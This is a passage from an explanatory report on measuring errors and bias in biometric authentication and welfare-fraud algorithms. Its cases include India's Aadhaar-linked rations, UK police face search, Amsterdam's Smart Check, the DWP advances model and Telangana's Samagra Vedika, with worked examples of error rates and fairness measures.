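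The committee's recommendation that the expansion of benefit payments be "aligned with authentication reliability" could matter more. If officials followed it strictly, no new scheme could require Aadhaar until they had shown that its beneficiaries could pass the check. But nobody can apply the rule without failure rates for each scheme, and the committee did not ask for them. Meanwhile, UIDAI told the committee that one of the year's targets was to bring more schemes into the system.

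UIDAI also reported a backlog of about 170 million compulsory biometric updates for children who have turned 5 or 15, and planned to clear it over five years. Under the rules the official auditors described, UIDAI deactivates a child's number if nobody updates the child's biometrics within two years. Enforcing that rule before clearing the backlog could leave many children without a working number, although by law no child may lose a benefit for lack of one. UIDAI has waived the update fee for children aged 7 to 15 for a year from October 2025 and is holding camps to update their biometrics.

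The food committee's July 2026 report, which Joseph summarises, is the closest Parliament has come to looking at both kinds of error. Because biometric checks were still failing, the committee asked for reliable alternatives and a quarterly review of every state's progress. It also noted that the PDS could cover another 7.9 million people under its legal ceiling, and wanted states to find eligible households missing from the list. But it did not say how many people had lost rations because of a failed check.

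The committee did report that states removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, equal to a third of the 205 million that exist today, and it credited the deletions with improving the targeting of the subsidy. That may be true of many of the cards, but probably not of most of those cancelled in Jharkhand.

The committee also reported 29.1 million "suspect beneficiaries". The main categories are 22 million inactive ration cards, 3 million duplicate beneficiaries, 3.4 million dead ones and 560,000 who are supposedly over 100 years old. These add up to roughly 29 million only if each inactive card counts as one person. If the 22 million are cards, they would cover about 62 million people at Delhi's average for unused cards. A state that plans to verify these beneficiaries needs to know whether the 22 million are cards or people. The committee recommended checking them within a time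 limit, which is the right response provided that states do not automatically delete anyone who misses the deadline.

### Social audits

In a social audit, the people named in an official record check whether it is true. The method grew out of public hearings that villagers and campaigners held in Rajasthan in the 1990s. India's rural job-guarantee law of 2005 provided for social audits of the scheme, and the National Food Security Act of 2013 requires them for ration shops.

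A team obtains the records, such as a list of wages paid or grain sold, then goes from house to house and reads each entry to the person it concerns. The team then reads out the discrepancies to the village at a public hearing, where the officials or dealers responsible have to answer.

If the shop's record shows that Sunita collected 20 kg of grain in August, the team asks her whether she did. She might reply that she got 12 kg, or that she was away that month. Her neighbours may know of people who are missing from the record because the machine failed to authenticate them. The team can do all this without a biometric database and without asking UIDAI why she scanned her finger.

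In 2022, food-rights campaigners used a similar method in two Jharkhand villages, comparing rations with dealers' records, though this was not an official social audit. They found shortfalls that an auditor looking only at authentication records would have missed.

The method has weaknesses. People may be afraid to accuse the dealer they depend on for next month's food, and a hearing makes private matters public. A team needs officials to hand over electronic records in a form that villagers can read. Villagers also can't tell why a scan failed, because only UIDAI holds the stored fingerprint.

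## How are biometric systems tested for unequal error?

A laboratory test can show whether the matching software works worse for farm labourers than for clerks, because the tester runs scans from known people directly through the software. A social audit can find people who went without grain, but it can't show this difference in the software's performance.

### From pairs of scans to a gap between groups

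Suppose a tester wants to compare how well fingerprint software works for farm labourers and for office workers.

1. She takes at least two scans of a finger from each person, and records who the person is and which group they belong to.
2. She makes genuine pairs, which are two scans of the same finger, and impostor pairs, which are scans from two different people in the same group.
3. The software scores every pair, and she applies one threshold to all of them.
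4. She counts the errors in each group separately and compares the rates.

For a group *g* and a threshold *t*, the two error rates are:

False non-match rate = genuine pairs in *g* that score below *t* ÷ all genuine pairs in *g*

False match rate = impostor pairs in *g* that score *t* or more ÷ all impostor pairs in *g*

The tester has to use the same threshold for both groups because a ration shop uses one threshold for everybody. If she set a separate threshold for each group so that 2% of genuine pairs failed in both, the false non-match rates would be equal however badly the software read labourers' fingers.

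The figures in this example are invented.

| | Farm labourers | Office workers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs | 4,000 | 4,000 | | |
| Rejected | 320 | 80 | | |
| False non-match rate | 8% | 2% | 6 percentage points | 4 |
| Impostor pairs | 100,000 | 100,000 | | |
| Accepted | 10 | 20 | | |
| False match rate | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 percentage points | 2 |

The software rejects labourers four times as often as office workers, a difference of 60 rejections in every 1,000 genuine comparisons. It accepts impostors twice as often among office workers, but the difference is only one in every 10,000 impostor comparisons.

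ISO/IEC 19795-10, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on differences in biometric performance between demographic groups (ISO, 2024), defines both the gap and the ratio between groups' error rates. A tester should report both, because either can mislead alone. Rates of 0.001% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 100 but by about a tenth of a percentage point. Rates of 30% and 40% have a ratio of about 1.3 but differ by 100 people in every 1,000.

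One common measure for comparing more than two groups divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For three groups with rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2%, so the measure is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. It can't be calculated if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero. It also doesn't show which group has the highest rate, so readers still need the separate rates.

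### How many people does a test need?

A group with no errors in a test may still have a high error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no errors in 3,000 trials can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*.

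| Trials with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose a tester finds 30 people with leprosy who still have usable fingerprints, scans each of them once, and the software recognises them all. The software's actual false non-match rate for people like them could still be nearly 10%, several times the rate for office workers in the example above. The tester needs more people. Scanning the same 30 people 100 times each would not solve the problem, because failures cluster in the same people, as UIDAI's early trials showed.

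In a small group, false match rates are easier to measure than false non-match rates, the errors that deny people their rations, because 300 people make 44,850 impostor pairs but only 300 genuine pairs. The impostor pairs are not fully independent, since each person appears in 299 of them, but they still provide far more data.

Detecting a difference between two groups also takes many people. If the actual false non-match rates are 2% and 4%, a tester needs about 1,140 people in each group, with one genuine pair per person, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

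### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

The best-known early study of unequal error is Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and found that it made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, so the results could not show whether face recognition had the same problem. But according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted NIST, the US standards institute, to look for demographic differences in face recognition.

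NIST published its results in December 2019. It had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, and the accuracy of most varied between groups, according to the news site MeriTalk. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex* (2019) reports that the test used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from State Department, Department of Homeland Security and FBI databases.

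NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) had records of race for police mugshots but only country of birth for the other photographs. It used country of birth as a rough substitute for race, and limited this part of the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. This is reasonable for comparing Poland with Kenya, but it would be less useful within India, where people from Nagaland and Punjab have the same country of birth.

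The finding that drew the most attention was that some one-to-one algorithms had false match rates for people from East Africa up to 100 times the baseline. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replies that, outside Somalia, nearly all the comparisons between countries still gave false match rates below 1%. On the mugshots, only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. The association represents companies that sell such systems, but its arithmetic is right, since 100 times a baseline of 3 in 100,000 is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

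Whether a false match rate of 3 in 1,000 is low depends on the use. A thief who tries one stolen identity would nearly always fail, but a police force that compares one photograph with those of 10,000 similar people should expect about 30 false matches.

NIST still runs these tests, and *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, explains how it now measures one-to-one error. For false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 impostor comparisons succeed overall. It calculates separate rates for five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, then publishes ratios between the groups' rates, such as South Asia to Eastern Europe and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35. It compares only people of the same sex, age group and region. This makes the test harder, because software can easily tell an old man from a young woman, while a real impostor may well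 resemble the victim.

To measure false non-matches, NIST compares airport immigration photographs with good-quality portraits, at a threshold that accepts 1 in 100,000 impostor comparisons. Its summary table for this test gives the best and worst rates among regions of birth but doesn't break them down by age or sex. An official choosing software for Indian pensioners could therefore look up how often each algorithm confuses one South Asian with another, but not how often it fails to recognise a South Asian woman of 80.

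The two errors also have different causes. According to NIST, false matches vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, and one possible reason is that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups. False non-matches depend heavily on photo quality. They can happen when there is too little light on dark skin, or when the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. A test with good photos would probably have missed the problem of Ghisi Devi, the pensioner whose face matched only outdoors.

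### A test of the British police's face search

British police use software to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million pictures taken in custody. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the interior ministry, the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025.

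This is a one-to-many search, so NPL measured slightly different errors. A false positive occurs when the person in the photograph is not in the database but the software returns somebody. A miss occurs when the person is in the database but the software does not return them.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and gender. NPL used selfies and photographs of them from a custody-style camera, a smartphone and an ordinary digital camera. It searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody pictures, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men.

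NPL ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own picture in the database and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and this rate hardly varied between groups. But it also returns a list of candidates when the right person is not in the database. Differences between groups appeared once NPL set a threshold.

| Group | False positives at a threshold of 0.8 | Misses at a threshold of 0.9 |
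|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 8.1% |

False positive rates are calculated from searches for people who were not in the database, and miss rates from searches for people who were. The false positive rate for Black people as a whole, 5.5%, doesn't show the difference between women and men, so testers need to look at combinations of groups. The false positive rate also varied by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

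The next table shows how the threshold changed the comparison between Black and White women.

| Threshold | False positives, Black women | False positives, White women | Gap, in percentage points | Ratio | Misses, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 | 12 | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 | About 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 | None | 2.6% |
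| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | None | 8.1% |

As the setting rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the ratio increased from 5 to about 100, while the gap shrank by more than four-fifths. Far fewer searches for Black women produced a false positive at the stricter setting, but the ratio alone would make it look much worse for them.

The ratio of 100 is also imprecise. The false positive rate for White people as a whole was 0.04%, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could move it, was also 0.04 percentage points. The two figures would match like this if all the false positives came from one volunteer. Even so, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between White people and the other two groups less than once in 1,000 tests.

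The small number of volunteers also limits what the zeros at 0.90 can show. If all 3,914 searches were independent, the rule of three would put the actual false positive rate below 0.08%. But the searches came from only 401 people, and if one photograph of a person matches a stranger, others of that person are likely to match the same stranger. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If each counts as one trial, their false positive rate could be as high as 5%.

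The test was also easier than police work. The photographs were mostly clear, and the real database is about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. The real database also has a different mix of people. The test database had equal numbers from each group, but in the national arrest figures NPL used, about 69% of arrests were of White men and 1% were of Black women. A White man probably has many more lookalikes in the real database than in the test, so the gaps between groups may differ from those NPL measured.

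The people most at risk from a false positive are those in the database, because an officer may question them. NPL therefore estimated who would wrongly be ranked first if the police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the false top candidates, while the figures for white men would be 69% and 29%. NPL also found that the choice of whom to search for could affect the balance between groups more than the software's bias.

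### What the police did with the results

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

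That fall does not show how many real suspects the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced false positives from 33% of searches for absent people to zero, but increased misses from 0.2% to 8.1%. The police would probably have lost a larger share of true matches, because blurred security images tend to score lower than clear photographs. They could have estimated the loss by following up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed.

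The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say what threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In NPL's test, it did so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police were using a threshold at which at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a stranger. The Home Office described this as bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

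The Home Office also said that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that the police never treat a match as evidence. It bought a new algorithm and said the police could use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) records the data regulator's disappointment that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

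Human checks offer protection, but they do not always work. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after face recognition software flagged him as a possible suspect. The force told him that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest. It denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had also looked at the pictures, which means they repeated the software's mistake. Choudhury learned what had happened only after he complained.

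The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some checked too little before acting on one. The inspectors also said the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced government plans for a new oversight body and a law on police use of biometrics.

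NPL's test was good and measured a serious problem. But the police had been using this version of the software since 2021, and Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. Nobody had decided in advance how large a difference was acceptable, so when the results came, the police could weigh them against the leads they would lose.

### What the international standard requires

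ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, requires testers to specify in advance the groups, the error rates, the size of difference they are looking for and the number of people they need. They must also report any differences between the test and real use, such as clearer photographs. The standard covers failures to enrol and failures to capture a scan as well as matching errors. This matters for fingerprints because someone whose finger gives no usable image may never be counted in a false non-match rate.

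Testers should also find out which group people belong to without using the scan itself, for example by asking what work they do. If a tester instead sorted people into labourers and office workers by how worn their fingerprints looked, she would almost certainly find that "labourers" failed more often, whatever their jobs were.

The standard discusses age, sex, ethnicity and skin lightness in detail. It lists injuries, missing fingers and disabilities as relevant but does not cover them explicitly, and its lists don't mention occupation. A tester could use the standard's method for farm labourers or people with leprosy, but someone would have to ask for it. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page from the German standards body, shows that work on a revision began in January 2025.

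ISO does not say how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable and leaves that to regulators and buyers. This is sensible, since a difference that is harmless in a phone lock may be unacceptable in a pension office. But without a limit, a government can publish a test that follows the standard and keep using the system unchanged.

One part of NPL's definition of fairness is too lenient. It counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Under that rule, a system is more likely to pass if the tester recruits fewer people, because a small test can't distinguish a real difference from chance. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but NPL judged the differences between groups too small to be significant. The Home Office's claim that its new algorithm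 has no significant bias has the same weakness unless readers know how large a difference the test could have detected.

A better rule would set a limit before testing, for example that no group's false non-match rate may exceed another's by more than 2 percentage points. The system would pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference was below that limit. A system tested on too few people would then not pass, which gives the government a reason to recruit more.

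### Which error matters depends on the use

In a police search, a false match does the most harm because it can send officers to an innocent person's door. Live cameras can also lead police to stop the wrong person. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says London police detained him for 30 minutes after a camera misidentified him. Wilding and Boffey report that he is taking legal action.

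In a one-to-one check at a ration shop, the main danger is a false non-match, where the system fails to match a person to their own record. A person with no fallback then loses a month's grain. When NIST published its 2019 report, MeriTalk quoted a remark that such an error might be "merely an inconvenience", as when a phone fails to unlock, which is true for someone who can type in a passcode instead.

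False matches matter in one-to-one checks too, particularly for payments. If the software mistakes women over 65 for one another more often than it does other people, a thief in that group has a better chance of getting into another older woman's account.

A system that passes a fairness test for one use can therefore fail for another. NPL found that the British software produced no false positives in any group at a threshold of 0.90, so it was fair by that measure. But it missed 17% of searches for Black men and 1% for Asian men. Almost all of these misses happened because the right person's score was too low, as in a false non-match. If a pension office used the same software at that setting to check faces, it would wrongly turn away about one in six Black men on the first attempt.

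## What have audits of welfare algorithms found?

Many governments use software to flag suspicious benefit claims. This software is harder to audit than fingerprint or face matching, because often nobody knows the right answer. The National Physical Laboratory knew who was in every photograph when it tested the British police's face-matching software, whereas a benefits office uses a model because it doesn't know which claims are false.

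### When nobody knows the right answer

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and investigators find that 60 of the 100 are incorrect. An auditor can see that the model flagged 40 correct claims. But nobody investigated the other 900, so she can't tell how many incorrect claims the model missed, or what share of all correct claims it flagged.

The office can solve this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. If it checks 90 of the 900 and finds 9 incorrect, about 90 of the 900 are probably incorrect. Adding the other 810 to the 40 honest claimants the model flagged gives about 850 honest claimants, of whom the model flagged 4.7%.

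The investigators' verdicts may also be biased. If investigators check foreigners' claims more closely, they will find more mistakes in them, and a model trained on those verdicts will learn to flag foreigners. An auditor who relies on the same verdicts will then conclude that the model is accurate.

### Three measures of fairness that conflict

Auditors commonly use three measures to compare how a model treats different groups:

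- **Equal selection rates:** the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal false positive rates:** among people whose claims are correct, the model flags the same share of each group.
- **Calibration:** a score means the same thing in every group. If 70% of the men who score 0.7 have incorrect claims, so do 70% of the women who score 0.7. For a model that only flags claims, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of flags is right in each group.

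Each fairness criterion has a good argument for it. Equal selection rates spread the burden of investigation evenly across groups, equal false positive rates give honest people in every group the same protection against being wrongly flagged, and calibration means investigators have equally good grounds for suspecting everyone the model flags.

But a model generally can't meet all three if incorrect claims are more common in one group than in another (that is, if the groups have different base rates). In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, with 200 incorrect claims in A and 100 in B. The first row shows how the model treats group A, and the other rows show three ways it could treat group B.

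| | Incorrect claims flagged | Honest people flagged | Selection rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 80 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Group B, same false positive rate as A | 80 | 90 | 17% | 10% | 47% |
| Group B, same share of right flags as A | 80 | 40 | 12% | 4.4% | 67% |
| Group B, same selection rate as A | 100 | 140 | 24% | 15.6% | 42% |

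Better software would not remove the conflict unless it stopped flagging honest people altogether. Suppose the model flags the same number of people in each group, and the same share of those flags are correct. It then flags the same number of honest people, *k*, in each group. Group A has 800 honest claimants and group B has 900, so the false positive rates, *k*/800 and *k*/900, are equal only if *k* is zero.

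### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more incorrect applications among those it investigated, and avoid bias. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives the results in detail.

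Smart Check calculated a score from 15 facts about an applicant, none of which was gender, ethnic background or another characteristic protected by discrimination law. If the score was above 0.56, the application went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained the model on past investigations and admitted that the verdicts in them were partly subjective.

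To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
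| Flags that were mistaken | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| All applicants mistakenly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Three of the four measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants. The other, the third, shows bias against Dutch applicants, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong. The figures imply that reviewers considered 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones worth investigating, and the measures disagree because of this difference in base rates. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes on a complicated form, or the reviewers may have judged them more harshly.

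The city chose the last measure because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to mistakenly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers had been biased too: they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

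The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among applications that had not, it did the reverse. The retrained model mistakenly flagged almost the same share of each group. But the share of flags that were mistaken now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate differed more between full-time parents and other applicants.

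People involved disagreed about whether to continue. According to the Pulitzer Center, one critic told reporters that using the model on real people had "fundamental" problems that nobody could fix, while Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, saw a chance to remove bias. The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach in the Dutch government's register of algorithms.

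From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model live on all new applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to mistakenly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to mistakenly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, and investigators found problems about as often as before. The city shelved Smart Check in November 2023.

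The project overview on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more positive. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported because they published the counts behind it. But the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Three months of applications may also have been too few to measure bias precisely.

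Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The correction had worked on old applications, and the city would not have learned that it failed on new ones if it had stopped measuring before the pilot.

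### The British benefits model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance, a loan to cover their costs until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate the risk that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

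The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had to use freedom of information law to obtain an 11-page analysis from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the model's effects, and that DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias.

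DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model flagged them and how often those flags were right. A flag counts as right if an employee then refused the advance. Each figure is a group's rate divided by the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often the flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
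| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people aged 66 and over, the ratios were 49.24 and 0.23, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The model was clearly worse for people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and was right just over half as often. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for older groups and promised to retrain it.

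Whether the model treated non-UK nationals fairly depends on the measure. It flagged them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, so it fails the test of equal selection rates. But its flags were correct about equally often for both groups, so it passes the test closest to calibration. Together, these results mean that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

DWP used its own measure, which counted a result as good if both ratios moved in the same direction, so it approved of the results for couples and people reporting an illness. This test is too lenient. Suppose that 40% of the flags on single people were right. Then only 9.6% of the flags on couples would be right. If both groups made the same number of requests, single people would get 600 mistaken flags out of every 1,000, while couples would get 750 out of 830. The model would mistakenly flag couples 25%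 more often than single people, and DWP would still call the result good. If only 10% of the flags on single people were right, the model would mistakenly flag couples less often. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because DWP published the ratios without the rates behind them.

The analysis also doesn't cover race, sex or disability. DWP requires at least 70% of people to have answered its optional equality questions before it uses the answers, and too few of the people the model flagged had done so. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

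Some of DWP's methods are good. It sends employees a random sample of low-risk requests along with those the model flags, and does not tell them which are which. This makes them less likely to refuse a request just because the model flagged it, and lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses. By this comparison, the model finds fraud about three times as often as random checks. Honest claimants whose requests an employee approves typically wait one extra day. But the analysis does not estimate how many refusals were mistakes, and wrongful refusal is the most serious exclusion error for someone with no money for rent.

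In December 2025, DWP added the model to the government's public register of algorithms. In the entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withholds 17 fields, including how many requests the model scores, what data it was trained on, how complete those data were, and the model's name. DWP believes these details could help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to hide what the model looks for, since people could change their claims to avoid it, but not to hide how many requests it scores, which would tell a fraudster almost nothing. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

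Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. It has not said what the model cost to build and run.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the IMA relied on classified information from DWP for its assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That may well be true, but Smart Check did not use protected characteristics either, and it still flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often. A model can learn to treat foreigners differently through facts that correlate with nationality, such as a short work history in the country. The IMA also said it was satisfied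 with DWP's safeguards, but outsiders cannot check its reasons.

DWP had not published the results of any retraining by April 2026. It wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness that July, and Parliament published the letter in September (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review.

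### Telangana's record matching

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who is eligible for benefits. It combines records from up to 30 government databases, including those on vehicles, property and electricity use. A family with a car can't have a food card, for example, so the system looks for a car registered to anyone in the household.

The databases spell names and addresses in different ways, so the software has to work out which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explain how such software, known as entity resolution, generally works:

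1. It cleans the records and groups those that might match, so that it does not have to compare every record with every other.
2. It scores each pair by how similar the details are. Telangana appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name.
3. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person and joins their records into one profile.

The threshold involves the same trade-off as in fingerprint matching, but here false matches cause the harm, because a person loses food when the software matches her with someone else's record.

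Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that Samagra Vedika confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and officials rejected his family's application for a food card. Officials could overrule the system, but had to give reasons and evidence. Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, who is in her sixties and peels garlic for a living, traced the car's real owner with help from a charity. Officials then admitted the mistake but said her family's income was too high, which the reporters found was untrue.

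An official in Telangana could often find the right answer by visiting the family and checking whether it had a car, unlike an auditor trying to detect fraud in Amsterdam or Britain. The state cancelled 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. Its High Court dismissed a petition by the activist S. Q. Masood, but he appealed, and the Supreme Court of India criticised the state in April 2022. The Supreme Court's order in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) required field verification of all the cards cancelled under a 2016 central government directive, about 1.9 million.

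Error counts are public only because of this order. By July 2022, the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification, processed 205,734, and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

The Pulitzer Center concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. That is a fair minimum for the applications the state processed, but not for all 1.9 million cancelled cards. The 15,471 approvals are only 0.8% of that total, and people who applied were probably more likely to be eligible than those who didn't. Many who didn't apply may have been ineligible, but some may not have known that they could apply. The 7.5% may also be too low, because officials could find new reasons to refuse, as they did with Bee. If the same share of the remaining applications succeeded, about 37,000 households would get their cards back.

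The counts also don't show how many of the mistakes came from Samagra Vedika. Some cancellations came before 2016, when the state began using it for food cards, and others may have had different causes.

The state had claimed that the system attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. This may be compatible with the 7.5%, which is a share of applications rather than matches. But Jayesh Ranjan, the state's top IT official, said in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* that reporters had highlighted a single case of a genuine applicant losing out. By then the state had approved more than 15,000 applications after re-verification.

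Outsiders have not managed to test the software itself. Reporters asked for its source code and data formats under India's right to information law, but the state refused because Posidex, which built the software, had rights over them. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* describes repeated requests, appeals and visits to offices. Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to arrange a test of EntityMatch, the Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. It planned to submit invented records and see which ones the software matched, but gave up because the software cost too much.

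Such a test could have shown how readily the product confuses a Syed Ali with a Syed Hyder Ali, but not which threshold Telangana had chosen or how many families had lost food. The field checks provided some evidence of how many families had lost food, and did not require access to the code.

### Who started each audit, and what changed

| | Amsterdam | Britain | Telangana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The city, then journalists | DWP, then campaigners and MPs who pressed it to publish | An activist, through the courts |
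| Access for outsiders | Code, documents and totals from tests the city ran for them | Ratios between groups, and a partly blank register entry | Counts of re-verified applications, but no code |
| Result | The city abandoned the model | DWP promised to retrain the model and still uses it | The state approved 15,471 applications but kept the system |

Amsterdam gave the most access. European data protection law did not allow the city to release applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests and the city ran them, giving the journalists only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results. Still, the arrangement let outsiders examine the model's errors by age, gender, nationality and parenthood without seeing anyone's file.

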